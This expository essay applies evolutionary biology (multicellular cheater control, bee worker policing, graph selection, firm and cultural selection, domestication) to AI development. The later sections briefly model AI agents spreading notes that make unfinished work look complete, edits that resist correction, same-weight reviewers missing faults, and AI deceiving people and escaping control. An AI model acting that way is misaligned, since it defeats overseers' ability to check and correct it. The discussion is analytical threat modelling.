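Most animals begin as one fertilised egg, so their cells are genetically identical except for new mutations, and selection among the cells has little variation to act on. Suppose 10% of the cells in a population are cheats, which benefit from a group without doing their share of its work. If every new group grows from one cell, a tenth of the groups consist entirely of cheats and the rest contain none, so the cheats have no cooperating cells to exploit. If every group starts with ten cells picked at random, 65% of groups contain at least one cheat, usually alongside cooperating cells.

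*Multicellularity in animals* explains this in terms of relatedness (r), the probability that two individuals share a gene by common descent. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a sacrifice if rB > C, where B is the benefit to the recipients and C is the cost to the individual that makes it. Among identical cells r is 1, so selection favours any sacrifice whose benefit to the group exceeds its cost to the cell.

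Two experiments removed this protection. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, evolved two variants of the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, only one of which could fuse with other individuals. Every line that could fuse lost cooperation, and spore yield in these lines fell to about a third on average. The cause was mutants that invested less in the fungal body but competed well when fused with cooperators. Cooperation remained high in the lines that could not fuse.

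The other experiment used the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose cells live alone until they starve. They then gather into a fruiting body, in which some cells become spores and the rest die forming a stalk. According to WashU's *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, researchers grew 24 lines through 30 rounds, each time harvesting the spores and spreading about a million of them on a new plate. This mixed any new mutants with cells that still cooperated. Strassmann, one of the biologists involved, reports that 18 of the 24 lines evolved to cheat their ancestor. Many cells isolated from these lines could no longer form fruiting bodies by themselves.

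A single-cell start does not prevent mutations later in life, but in many animals the cells that will produce eggs and sperm (the germline) separate from the rest of the body early in development. A mutation in a skin cell may help that cell multiply, but offspring will not inherit it. *Wild Dictyostelium discoideum social amoebae show plastic responses* names an early germline and a single-cell start as the typical controls on conflict in multicellular organisms. Plants do without an early germline, since their flowers grow from tissue that has already produced stems and leaves.

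Genes within one organism could also compete to enter its eggs and sperm. Meiosis, the cell division that produces them, normally prevents this by giving both copies of a gene an equal chance. A gene can then leave more copies only by helping the organism reproduce. A variant that reached 90% of its carriers' offspring instead of 50% would have a 1.8-fold advantage while rare, and would spread even if its carriers had 40% fewer offspring. One real example is the t haplotype, a gene complex in house mice. Males with one copy pass it to most of their young, although mice with two copies usually die or are sterile.

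### Worker policing in honeybees

A honeybee colony does not start from a single cell, and its workers are not genetically identical. They cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker is more closely related to her own sons (r = 0.5) than to the queen's sons (0.25), so selection should favour laying. Her relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.375 if the queen mated with one male, but only 0.15 if she mated with ten, as honeybee queens typically do. Each worker therefore benefits from having her own sons and preventing other workers from having any.

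*Worker policing in the honeybee* (Ratnieks and Visscher, 1989) tested whether workers stop each other from reproducing. Ratnieks describes the method in his lecture slides, *Male Production*. The researchers used forceps to move eggs laid by queens and eggs laid by workers in queenless colonies into neighbouring cells of one comb, then put the comb in another hive. After an hour, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone. All 15 colonies removed worker-laid eggs in preference to queen-laid ones.

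According to *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014), earlier experiments of this kind found that workers killed about 98% of worker-laid eggs but also about 50% of queen-laid ones. An error rate that high would make policing very wasteful. Moving the eggs with forceps seems to have caused most of the errors, because over two days workers removed only 9.6% of undisturbed queen-laid eggs from the cells for males and 4.1% from the cells for workers. The queen soon replaced most of the removed eggs.

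In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) studied how often workers lay eggs and how quickly other workers remove them, a behaviour called policing. He used an inherited enzyme to identify the mothers of 1,950 eggs from four colonies, and separately timed the removal of worker-laid eggs. The number left halved about every 27 minutes. After correcting for eggs that had already been removed, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of male eggs, with a plausible range of 4% to 14%. Only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son, so policing eliminates nearly all the reproductive benefit of laying eggs but doesn't stop workers from laying them.

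It also makes cheating rarer. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers should lay eggs in a large colony without policing. If r is the relatedness between workers, the proportion at which laying and working pay equally well is

(1 − r) / (1 + r)

If relatedness alone restrained honeybee workers (r = 0.3), 54% of them would be expected to lay eggs. About 40% do in colonies that have lost their queen, where policing stops, compared with between 0.01% and 0.1% in colonies with a queen. Most of the workers' restraint therefore seems to come from enforcement.

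Relatedness does not fully explain which species police. According to Ratnieks's slides, workers police in all seven studied species where they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but also in seven of 34 other species. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists have neglected another reason for policing, which is that egg-laying by workers makes the colony less productive. Workers also commonly evade policing. For example, some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape it, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's.

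### Population structure

A population's layout can suppress selection without any policing. *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, 2005) explains how, starting from a model called the Moran process. At each step of the model, one member, picked with probability proportional to its fitness, produces an offspring that replaces a member picked at random.

Suppose one member of a population of N has a new variant with fitness r (no longer relatedness), and everyone else has a fitness of 1. With i carriers, the chance that their number rises at the next step is proportional to r × i × (N − i), because a carrier must reproduce and a non-carrier must disappear. The chance that it falls is proportional to i × (N − i). The odds of a rise against a fall are therefore always r to 1. The variant is like a gambler who starts with one coin, has a slight edge in every bet and plays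 until he has either N coins or none. Its probability of taking over is

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

For N = 100 and r = 1.1, the fixation probability in the Moran process is 9.1%. Kimura's formula gives 18% for the same values. The Moran figure is lower because lifespans also vary by chance in that process, which makes drift twice as strong.

Lieberman and colleagues then put each member at a fixed position in a network and specified which positions its offspring can occupy. If all positions change occupants equally often, the formula still holds, so a grid or a ring gives the same probability as a well-mixed population.

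The result changes if 100 members are arranged in a line and each can replace only the neighbour to its right. Nothing ever replaces the leftmost member, so its descendants eventually fill the line. A new variant takes over only if it arises in the leftmost position, which has a probability of 1 in 100. A variant that arises elsewhere eventually disappears, and even a large advantage only delays this. The same holds for any network in which all lines of descent lead back to one position that nothing replaces. If two positions are never replaced, neither can displace the other, so the probability of a takeover is zero.

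Other structures amplify selection. In a star, every outer position exchanges offspring only with the centre. A variant at the edge must take over the centre before it can spread to other outer positions, so its advantage counts roughly twice. In a large star, r² replaces r in the formula.

| Structure with 100 members | Chance of takeover with a 10% advantage | Chance of takeover with a 10% disadvantage |
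|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 9.1% | About 3 in a million |
| One position supplies all replacements | 1% | 1% |
| Star | About 17% | About 2 in 10 billion |

More elaborate networks, which Lieberman and colleagues call super-stars, can make takeover almost certain for any variant with an advantage. But according to EvoLudo's *Evolutionary graph theory*, the average time to takeover grows without limit as amplification increases. Amplification also depends on where variants first appear, and the star figures assume that a new variant is equally likely to arise anywhere. Adlam and colleagues (2015) found that a star does not amplify selection when variants arise during reproduction, because most offspring land in the centre, where the next arrival soon replaces them. Suppression seems easier to achieve, because it needs only a source that nothing else can replace.

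### Stem cells and cancer

Tissues that renew themselves have such sources. In blood, long-lived stem cells produce intermediate cells, which produce the mature cells that do the work and die. Suppose ten stem cells can replace one another and supply 90 other cells. A mutation with a 10% advantage has a 10% chance of arising in a stem cell and, if it does, about a 15% chance of taking over the other nine. Its overall chance of taking over the tissue is therefore about 1.5%, compared with 9.1% in a well-mixed tissue of the same size. Lieberman and colleagues expected the tissues of long-lived organisms to have this kind of structure because it suppresses the evolution of cancer.

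A tissue structure that hinders cells which divide too fast also preserves cells that work badly, and some of those may later turn cancerous, for instance because they cannot repair their DNA. *Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection to minimize cancer risk?* points out that mutations that harm the cell carrying them are more likely to take over in a line of cells than in a well-mixed tissue. The safest structure therefore depends on which mutations usually start a cancer.

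Cancer develops when these controls fail. A cell that should have divided a few times and died regains the ability to renew itself and becomes a new source of cells within the tissue. Its descendants undergo the selection among tumour cells that Lewontin described, but how far they can evolve is limited because they are not passed on through the germline. Nearly all tumours die with the body, so each new cancer has to start again from normal cells.

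Transmissible cancers also escape this limit. Rainey describes tumours that pass as living cells between dogs, between Tasmanian devils and between shellfish. These tumours have become separate lineages that accumulate mutations and undergo natural selection over many generations. Once cancer cells can spread from one body to another, selection among them can continue indefinitely.

### Deployed AI models as body cells

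A company that offers a popular AI model runs many copies of it, called instances, at once. Instances resemble the cells of a body more than a breeding population. They all start from the same file of weights, much as body cells start from one egg. What an instance picks up during a conversation usually disappears afterwards, because it does not change the file. An instance that flatters its user into a good rating leaves no more copies than an honest one.

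In Lieberman and colleagues' terms, the file is in the one position that supplies all replacements. Selection among instances has no effect, but nothing among the instances removes a bad file either. If an update makes the model worse, every new instance is worse until the developer notices.

The comparison fails in one respect, because some of what happens in instances can affect later models. Developers can train those models on conversations that users rated highly. This is artificial selection, since developers choose what to use, but it can still favour flattery if users reward it.

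If AI instances had persistent memories that were copied to new instances, natural selection could act on them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents that keep notes on how to do their jobs. Every hour it replaces them with new agents, copying each old agent's notes in proportion to that agent's success. A note that makes agents 5% more successful, if it survives its first few rounds, would spread from one agent to half of them in about 142 rounds, or six days. The note might describe a useful shortcut or a way to make unfinished work look complete. All the agents would still have identical weights. If the company copied notes only once a month, the note would take almost 12 years to spread that far. Starting every agent from one approved set of notes would stop selection among agents.

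Agents that can modify shared code or instructions are more like body cells with access to the germline. One agent's edit could reach every later instance without outcompeting anything. Over many rounds, selection could also act on the edits, because an edit that makes later agents less likely to change it will tend to last.

The obvious defence is policing, in which other agents or people review each edit before it takes effect. The honeybee evidence suggests that this can work even when some violations continue, provided that reviewers catch nearly all of them. But bees removed most worker-laid eggs because they could tell them apart from a queen's. Reviewers that run on the same weights as the agent they check may overlook the same problems it does. Effective policing also reduced egg-laying only because natural selection acted on the workers over many generations. AI agents would need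 training to respond to policing in the same way.

Identical instances may cooperate well, but this does not make them safe for people. Worker policing keeps a honeybee colony productive, which helps it compete with other colonies. Similarly, a developer that prevents its agents from exploiting each other may get a more competitive product. Customers and companies still choose between models, so the selection that Hendrycks describes can continue at that level. That selection would disappear only if a single unit had no rivals, as under a world government.

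### Rainey's account of humans and AI

Rainey asks whether humans and AI could become parts of a larger evolutionary individual, which he acknowledges is speculative. His main requirement, which dependence on AI alone does not meet, is that the combination must reproduce as a unit, with offspring combinations that resemble their parents.

Today's large language models do not meet this requirement. Rainey says they persist without descent, since developers retrain and update them while people reproduce separately. Such systems can still change which human traits succeed. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary of an earlier paper by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, notes that AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education.

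Rainey sees two ways humans and AI could form a combined unit. AI systems might first reproduce and evolve by themselves, and then they and humans might come to depend on each other, as the microbes that formed the complex cell did. Their interests could conflict, so the partnership would need policing or a way to choose better partners. Alternatively, AI could become part of what parents pass on to their children. In Rainey's example, society gives each child an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. Families with different systems might then have different numbers of children, and selection would act on the combination of human and AI.

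Inheritance within families seems unlikely to have much effect soon. Human generations last about 25 years, while a new AI model has recently become the most capable every few weeks. A child's system would probably depend far more on new technology than on the parents' system. In the Price equation, the transmission term would then outweigh the term for selection among families.

Businesses are a more plausible case because they could reproduce faster. Rainey notes that they vary and compete but do not ordinarily have offspring. If a company's routines, knowledge and decisions were encoded in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system into a new setting, where it would recruit new staff and run a similar company. Competition could then favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most faithful descendants. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people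 by how well they complied with the system.

Starting the process would not necessarily give people control of the result. In the complex cell, one of the original microbes gave rise to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondria. Hochberg says such a transition would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. But a more stable whole does not necessarily benefit the parts that lost their autonomy. If the parts are people, suppressing competition among them could also suppress their ability to leave or object.

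## Weak selection among firms and cultures

Even if a developer stops its own AI instances from competing, competition between developers could still favour harmful traits. Hendrycks's argument relies on this, since he expects firms that delegate more to AI and worry less about the law to displace more careful firms. How quickly that would happen depends on how strongly markets select among firms. Economists have measured this selection in other industries, and several found it surprisingly weak.

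### Alchian's argument

The classic case for market selection is Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Blume and Easley (2007) note in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models assume firms maximise profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Alchian thought that "maximise profits" was useless advice under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible outcomes. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has a smaller risk of a large loss, neither is simply the maximum. He proposed to look instead at which firms survive. Whatever firms intend, those that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear.

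Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the travellers still moving would be the ones on that road, even though no traveller had changed route. Similarly, an economist can predict that higher wages will reduce the labour an industry uses relative to capital, even if no firm adjusts its workforce. Firms that already used less labour have lower costs and are more likely to survive.

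A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, so this kind of selection does not produce the best possible firms. Alchian compared it to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. Survivors may also be lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss catches up. Alchian wrote that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and a dozen after a thousand years. (The usual formula gives about 78 and 8.) A firm that has lasted a century may therefore owe its age to chance, and we can't tell whether it does without knowing how many firms started.

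Alchian believed that real firms, rather than acting at random, copy whatever successful rivals have in common and sometimes innovate by copying imperfectly. He called imitation, innovation and positive profits the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. He also distinguished the probability that firms try a practice from the probability that it survives once tried, the distinction behind arrival bias.

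### Routines and inertia

The economist Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour persists. A firm's profits come from the methods it has already used. If firms choose their methods afresh each year, the survivors will do no better next year than the failures would have done. Winter and Richard Nelson later proposed that a firm's routines, its habitual ways of working, play the part of genes.

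A car factory studied by Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson suggests that a firm's routines can hold knowledge. According to Syverson's *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (2012), defects per car fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks of production. When a second shift then started work, its defect rate was immediately lower than the first shift's, even though the first shift had two months' more experience. Much of what the first shift had learned was evidently built into the factory's equipment and procedures by then.

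The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in the 1970s and 1980s that organisations change too little to adapt in the way Alchian supposed. Customers, investors and employees prefer organisations that perform reliably, and reliability requires routines that stay the same. Selection therefore favours organisations that are hard to change. Reorganising is also dangerous, because it replaces routines that worked with untested ones. On this view, industries change mainly when new organisations replace old ones.

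Inertia partly answers Winter's objection, because it gives selection something stable to act on. But it makes imitation harder, and it means the survivors may be the most reliable firms rather than the most efficient. If conditions change faster than firms die, the industry may never catch up with them.

### Productivity gaps

Producers in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which they would not if markets removed the inefficient ones quickly. The usual measure is total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given combination of labour, capital and materials. Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2010) reports that in the average narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. It reports ratios of more than five to one in China and India.

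More productive plants are more likely to survive in almost every country and industry that economists have studied, so selection does operate, but their advantage fades. Syverson cites estimates that 60% to 80% of a productivity difference remains after one year. If the same rate applied every year, only 8% to 33% would remain after five. The true decline is probably slower, because random measurement errors make differences appear to fade faster than they do, but productivity is still far from perfectly inherited from one year to the next.

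*Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2009) estimates how much output countries lose because labour and capital do not move to where they would add most. If these inputs moved freely, another worker or machine would add about the same value in every plant. Hsieh and Klenow found large gaps between plants, and calculated that narrowing them to the American level would raise manufacturing productivity by 30% to 50% in China and 40% to 60% in India.

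The American benchmark depends heavily on how the data are cleaned. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared the cleaned census data that researchers normally use with what American plants originally reported. Even after they removed extreme values from both datasets, measured efficiency of allocation was about five times as high in the cleaned data for 2002 and 2007, and 50 times as high for 2012. Some of the contrast between countries may therefore come from how statisticians edit the data.

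### Productivity or profitability

Most of these studies measure output by revenue, so a plant can look productive because it charges high prices. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson avoided this problem by studying industries for which they had physical quantities as well as prices. The products included cardboard boxes, white bread and sugar, which differ little between producers.

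Plants that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less. Revenue therefore understated their efficiency, and earlier studies had mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival. Foster and colleagues separated the two and found that both helped plants survive, but a change in demand had four times the effect of an equally large change in physical productivity. Markets selected for profitability, as Alchian said, and profitability depended heavily on having customers. New plants were slightly more efficient than established ones but sold much less, and Syverson later attributed their lower sales to the time and investment needed to build a customer base.

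Selection can also work through growth, since a firm that expands makes its methods more common even if no rival closes. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, give the standard prediction as

Δsᵢ = f(πᵢ − π̄) × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is a firm's market share, πᵢ its productivity and π̄ the industry average. The function f increases with πᵢ − π̄, so firms with above-average productivity should gain market share. Dosi and colleagues tested this on about 36,000 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. In all four countries, productivity was only weakly related to growth. Industries became more productive mainly because firms improved, and less because more productive firms took business from less productive ones.

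An earlier study of French and Italian firms, which Dosi and colleagues cite, found that relative productivity explained only 3% to 5% of the variation in growth. Even an effect this small could matter if productivity leads lasted. Growth rates in the French data have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so if productivity explains 4% of the variance, a firm one standard deviation more productive than average grows about four points faster each year. If it kept its lead, it would double its size relative to the average firm in about 17 years. But if 30% of the lead disappeared each year, its total gain would be only about 14%. This calculation is rough because it combines different measures of productivity, but it suggests that selection among firms is weak largely because the traits it favors do not last.

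*Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) found that growth among new American firms was related mainly to productivity and hardly at all to profitability. This fits poorly with Alchian's argument, although growth and survival are different outcomes. *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) found that firms of intermediate labour productivity, rather than the most productive ones, expanded their fixed assets fastest.

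### Why markets tolerate inefficient firms

Market power is one reason selection among firms can be weak. A firm whose customers can't easily switch can waste money and still make a profit. Syverson compared 443 American manufacturing industries and found smaller productivity gaps between producers where products were easier to substitute for one another. He saw the same pattern in ready-mixed concrete. Concrete is expensive to transport, so producers compete mainly with others nearby. In areas with more construction, and therefore more producers close together, the least productive plants were more productive than their counterparts elsewhere.

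Firms also leave slowly because they have already paid for buildings and machines. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $110 to make, including $30 for a factory with no other use. The owner loses $10 per unit by staying open but would lose $30 per unit by closing, so the owner keeps the factory running until it wears out.

A lagging firm can catch up before it fails by imitating its competitors. This weakens selection among firms, just as sharing improvements weakens selection among lineages of AI models.

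The effect of a subsidy on selection depends on who gets it. If a government covers every firm's losses, inefficiency no longer matters for survival. If it supports only firms with political connections, selection may be as strong as before but favour connections over efficiency.

### Guided variation and biased transmission

Behaviour also spreads between people outside firms. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used models from population genetics to study culture in general, and distinguished several forces that compete with natural selection.

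In guided variation, people learn a behaviour from others, improve it through their own experience and pass on the improved version, as in Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian adaptation. Unlike selection, this does not require people to differ from each other. A village in which everyone plants too early can still learn to plant later.

Biased transmission means that people are more likely to copy some variants than others. They may judge a behaviour by its content, copy people with high status or copy the majority. The last of these, conformity, can stop a useful trait from spreading. In Boyd and Richerson's simplest model, conformity changes the frequency p of a trait by

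D × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

per generation, where D is the strength of conformity. The change is negative when p is below one half. If carriers also leave 5% more copies for other reasons, selection adds about 0.05 × p(1 − p). With D = 0.2, the trait declines unless more than 37.5% of the population already has it.

Guided variation belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. Biased transmission belongs in the selection term because it affects how many copies a variant leaves. But since people are choosing what to copy, it is closer to breeding than to natural selection, even when nobody intends the overall result.

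### Cultural attraction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that copying is the right starting point. People who retell a story reconstruct it from what they remember and what makes sense to them. In one of his examples, somebody tells *Little Red Riding Hood* but forgets to have the grandmother come out of the wolf. Listeners will tend to restore her escape when they retell the story. Sperber uses the term "attractors" for the versions that such changes converge on.

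Suppose retelling a story turns version A into version B 10% of the time and B into A 1% of the time. B will eventually make up 91% of tellings, whatever the starting point. Even if people repeat A 5% more often than B, A's eventual share rises only from 9% to 14%.

Joseph Henrich and Boyd replied in 2002 that strong attraction can make selection more important. If a culture has several strong attractors, people's versions will quickly gather around them, and even weak selection can then determine which one wins. They are right if versions rarely move from one attractor to another. In the example of the two stories, versions change too often for a 5% advantage to prevail.

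### Random copying of baby names

Cultural traits can also spread without any bias. Alexander Bentley, Matthew Hahn and Stephen Shennan tested this in *Random Drift and Culture Change* (2004). Their model is the Wright–Fisher process with a small chance that each new individual invents a variant instead of copying one. It produces a few very common variants and many rare ones, in proportions that closely match the popularity of first names in the twentieth-century United States. Prehistoric pottery decorations and patent citations showed a similar pattern.

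Parents could have preferences and still produce this match. Alex Mesoudi and Stephen Lycett found in simulations that strong conformity would produce a different pattern from random copying, but that people who merely ignored very common or very rare variants could produce nearly the same one. Mitchell Newberry and Joshua Plotkin later tracked names over time and found that rare names tended to become more common and common names less so, which random copying would not predict. Alchian had similarly argued that even if every manager of a firm judges carefully, their judgements may differ so much that together they look like random choices.

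### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that selection among cultures has become dangerously weak. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that humanity once lived in many small cultures, and that those with harmful norms suffered more from famine, disease and war. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged them into a few large cultures, which peace and wealth protect. Conditions also change faster now, and people revise their norms more often. Hanson therefore expects norms to become steadily more harmful. His main example is that most rich countries have birth rates too low to maintain their populations.

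He does not apply this to technology or business methods, because many firms still compete within each culture. He is concerned about norms that a whole society shares, such as the status of parenthood. Small, insular groups that have many children, such as the Amish, might eventually replace the main culture. He has since looked for ways to avoid this outcome, including futarchy, his earlier proposal to use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve an agreed goal.

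"Drift" here means any change that selection does not correct, so it is broader than random drift. This weakens the argument from birth rates, which have fallen in countries with very different religions and governments. That pattern suggests a common response to education, contraception and the cost of raising children more than an accumulation of accidents. Hanson could answer that the cause does not matter if nothing corrects the result. But a norm that reduces the number of descendants is harmful only when judged by reproductive success, and many people prefer smaller families.

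Selection among cultures is also slow where it still works. About 400,000 Amish people live in North America, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. At that rate, they would need almost two centuries to reach the present population of the United States. Social change or new technology could easily reverse the trend before then.

### AI developers

Hanson's conditions describe the leading AI developers quite well. There are few of them, investors protect them from losses, their circumstances change quickly, and their employees move between companies and read the same research. If they all came to accept the same careless practice, selection among developers would not have caused it and could not remove it.

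Having so few developers weakens selection because it leaves more to chance and gives customers less variety to choose from. But competition can still be strong for some traits. Customers who reach models over the internet can often switch more easily than a builder can find another concrete supplier, so Syverson's results suggest that differences in price or capability that customers notice could matter a great deal. Even a developer with no fear of bankruptcy can test many candidate models and discard most of them.

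A firm that investors fund ahead of profit doesn't face Alchian's test until the money runs out. A developer with enough funding to lose money for three years could outlast about 22 changes of the leading model, at the recent rate of one every seven weeks. During that time, investors decide which developers grow, which weakens selection by customers and favours whatever persuades investors, such as benchmark scores or rapid growth. Investors could also favour caution if they expected accidents to be expensive.

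Rapid imitation also weakens selection among developers, but rivals can copy only what they can see. They can easily see a new capability or a lower price, but they mostly can't see how carefully a company tests its models. Imitation may therefore spread the visible parts of a successful strategy without the precautions that made it safe.

A government that would rescue any national developer weakens selection among them, while one that awards contracts for military usefulness changes what is selected. Regulation can also change the selection criterion without removing competition. Greenstone, List and Syverson estimated that American air-pollution rules reduced the productivity of surviving plants in heavily polluting industries by 4.8%, compared with similar plants in counties with looser rules. Those plants stayed in business, although the estimate does not measure how many others closed.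 A safety requirement that lowered AI developers' productivity by a few percent would not necessarily drive them out of the market, even if it did not apply to some rivals.

Selection among states is weaker still, because conquest has rarely eliminated a state since 1945. States mostly change by learning and by copying each other. When a government builds military AI because it fears a rival, or a company cuts safety testing because it expects careful companies to fail, it is acting on a prediction and has not been selected for doing so.

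Hendrycks's outcome could therefore arise even if market selection is weak, as long as decision-makers believe it is strong. In Boyd and Richerson's terms, this would be guided variation, and it could be much faster than selection because every developer can change at once. It would also be easier to reverse, because evidence that careful companies survive, or a rule that also binds their rivals, could change what decision-makers expect without any company having to fail.

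## Human control over which AI systems are copied

Even if markets select only weakly among firms, each developer chooses which of its own AI models to copy. Boudry and Friederich compare these choices to those of animal breeders. They conclude that even ruthless competition between developers would not necessarily produce selfish AI systems.

### The domestication argument

Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. AI models meet it more fully. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

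Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks is that he uses "natural selection" in two senses. He relies on Lewontin's conditions, which dog breeding also satisfies, to show that natural selection acts on AI systems. But he bases his prediction of selfishness on what happens in the wild, where animals that protect themselves and gather resources nearly always leave more descendants. Dogs are a counterexample to inferring selfishness from Lewontin's conditions. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or stop it from breeding, so aggression towards people lowers a dog's fitness.

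Domestication doesn't make AI systems safe, as Boudry and Friederich stress. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. The argument implies only that AI systems will tend to have the traits wanted by the people selecting them.

Competition might still force developers to accept traits they do not want. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer despite commercial and national rivalry. Customers and regulators demanded safety, and companies that neglected it could suffer badly. For example, the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

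They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than a reactor and engineers understand much less about how it works inside. The difference in how visible failures are may matter as much. A plane crash is public and investigators can usually find the cause, whereas customers may never notice an AI system's mistakes, in which case they can't reward companies for making safer systems.

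### Tame foxes, toxic potatoes and feral mink

Breeders can select for tameness itself. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began selecting farmed silver foxes only for their behaviour towards people, and let fewer than a fifth reproduce. Lyudmila Trut, who continued the experiment, described the results in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). After ten generations, 18% of the pups belonged to the tamest class, which sought out people and whimpered for attention. After 20 generations the figure was 35%, and by 1999 it was between 70% and 80%.

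The foxes also changed in ways that nobody had selected for. A white patch on the head appeared in 12.4% of the tame foxes but 0.7% of other farmed foxes. The same genes might affect both tameness and coat colour, or the patch might have spread by genetic hitchhiking or drift. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where some of these traits already existed. It is therefore unclear how many of the changes were by-products of selection for tameness.

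Some by-products are dangerous. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous. The best-known case is the Lenape, which American breeders released in 1967 because it made excellent crisps. It contained about 30 milligrams of natural toxins per 100 grams, compared with about 8 in an ordinary potato, and growers had to abandon it in 1970. The breeders fully controlled which potatoes reproduced, but they had selected for frying quality and discovered the toxins only after releasing it.

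Domestic animals tend to have smaller brains than their wild relatives, and feral populations descended from escaped animals usually keep the smaller brains. Mink are an exception. In a 2023 study of 292 skulls, Dina Dechmann and colleagues found that farmed American mink in Poland had smaller braincases than wild mink in North America, but that feral mink in Poland had regained most of the lost size within about 50 generations.

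An AI system that escaped human control might therefore stay docile for a while. How long would depend on how much docility reduced its success at copying itself. A rare trait with a 5% advantage needs about 140 generations to reach half the population. That would take thousands of years in humans, but might take only days in software.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that the comparison with domestication is too reassuring. Their paper in the journal PNAS, *Evolvable AI*, concerns AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

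Genetic algorithms, which programmers have used since the 1960s to evolve solutions to difficult problems, belong to the breeder scenario. Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, is an example of the ecosystem scenario. Ray put a self-copying program of 80 instructions into a simulated computer and set no goal for its descendants. Parasites of only 45 instructions evolved, which lacked copying code and ran their neighbours' instead. Later programs resisted or exploited the parasites. The programs could not spread beyond the simulation.

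In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts the distinction and equates it with his own distinction between domestication and ferality. He rejects the suggestion that the Darwin Gödel Machine is moving towards an ecosystem, because people chose the programming tests that largely determine which of its agents reproduce. He is right that people set the criteria, although nobody has to approve each new agent.

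### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues' main objection is that farmers bred animals for traits unrelated to control. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, does not make them better at escaping. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which allows people to control other species. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, states that selection for intelligence will make AI systems more likely to deceive people and escape.

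Boudry responds with the example of chess computers, which programmers have made stronger for decades without making them harder to switch off. He argues that a drive for self-preservation has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess is a weak test, because a chess program has no information about people or about the computer it runs on. In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation. But breeders selected dogs and foxes for traits that affect control, and developers can do the same with AI systems, so the contrast with animals is also overstated.

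Geneticists have an equation for traits that breeders select together, which helps to locate the disagreement. Let z be the average controllability of a population of AI systems. Its change in one generation is

Δz = V × b + C × a

Here V is the heritable variance in controllability, and b is the strength of selection for it. C is the heritable covariance between controllability and cognitive ability, and a is the strength of selection for ability. If C is zero, as with milk and gate-opening, selecting for ability does not change controllability. If more capable systems tend to be harder to control, C is negative.

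Suppose V is 1, C is −0.4 and a is 1. Controllability then falls by 0.4 per generation if nobody selects for it. It stays level if developers select for it 40% as strongly as for ability, and rises if they select more strongly. Such selection also slows the growth of ability. If ability has a variance of 1 too, holding controllability level reduces the gain in ability from 1 to 0.84 per generation. Companies in a race might not accept that reduction, and Müller and colleagues mention a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. Neither side estimates C, which could change as systems become more capable.

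### Many independent breeders

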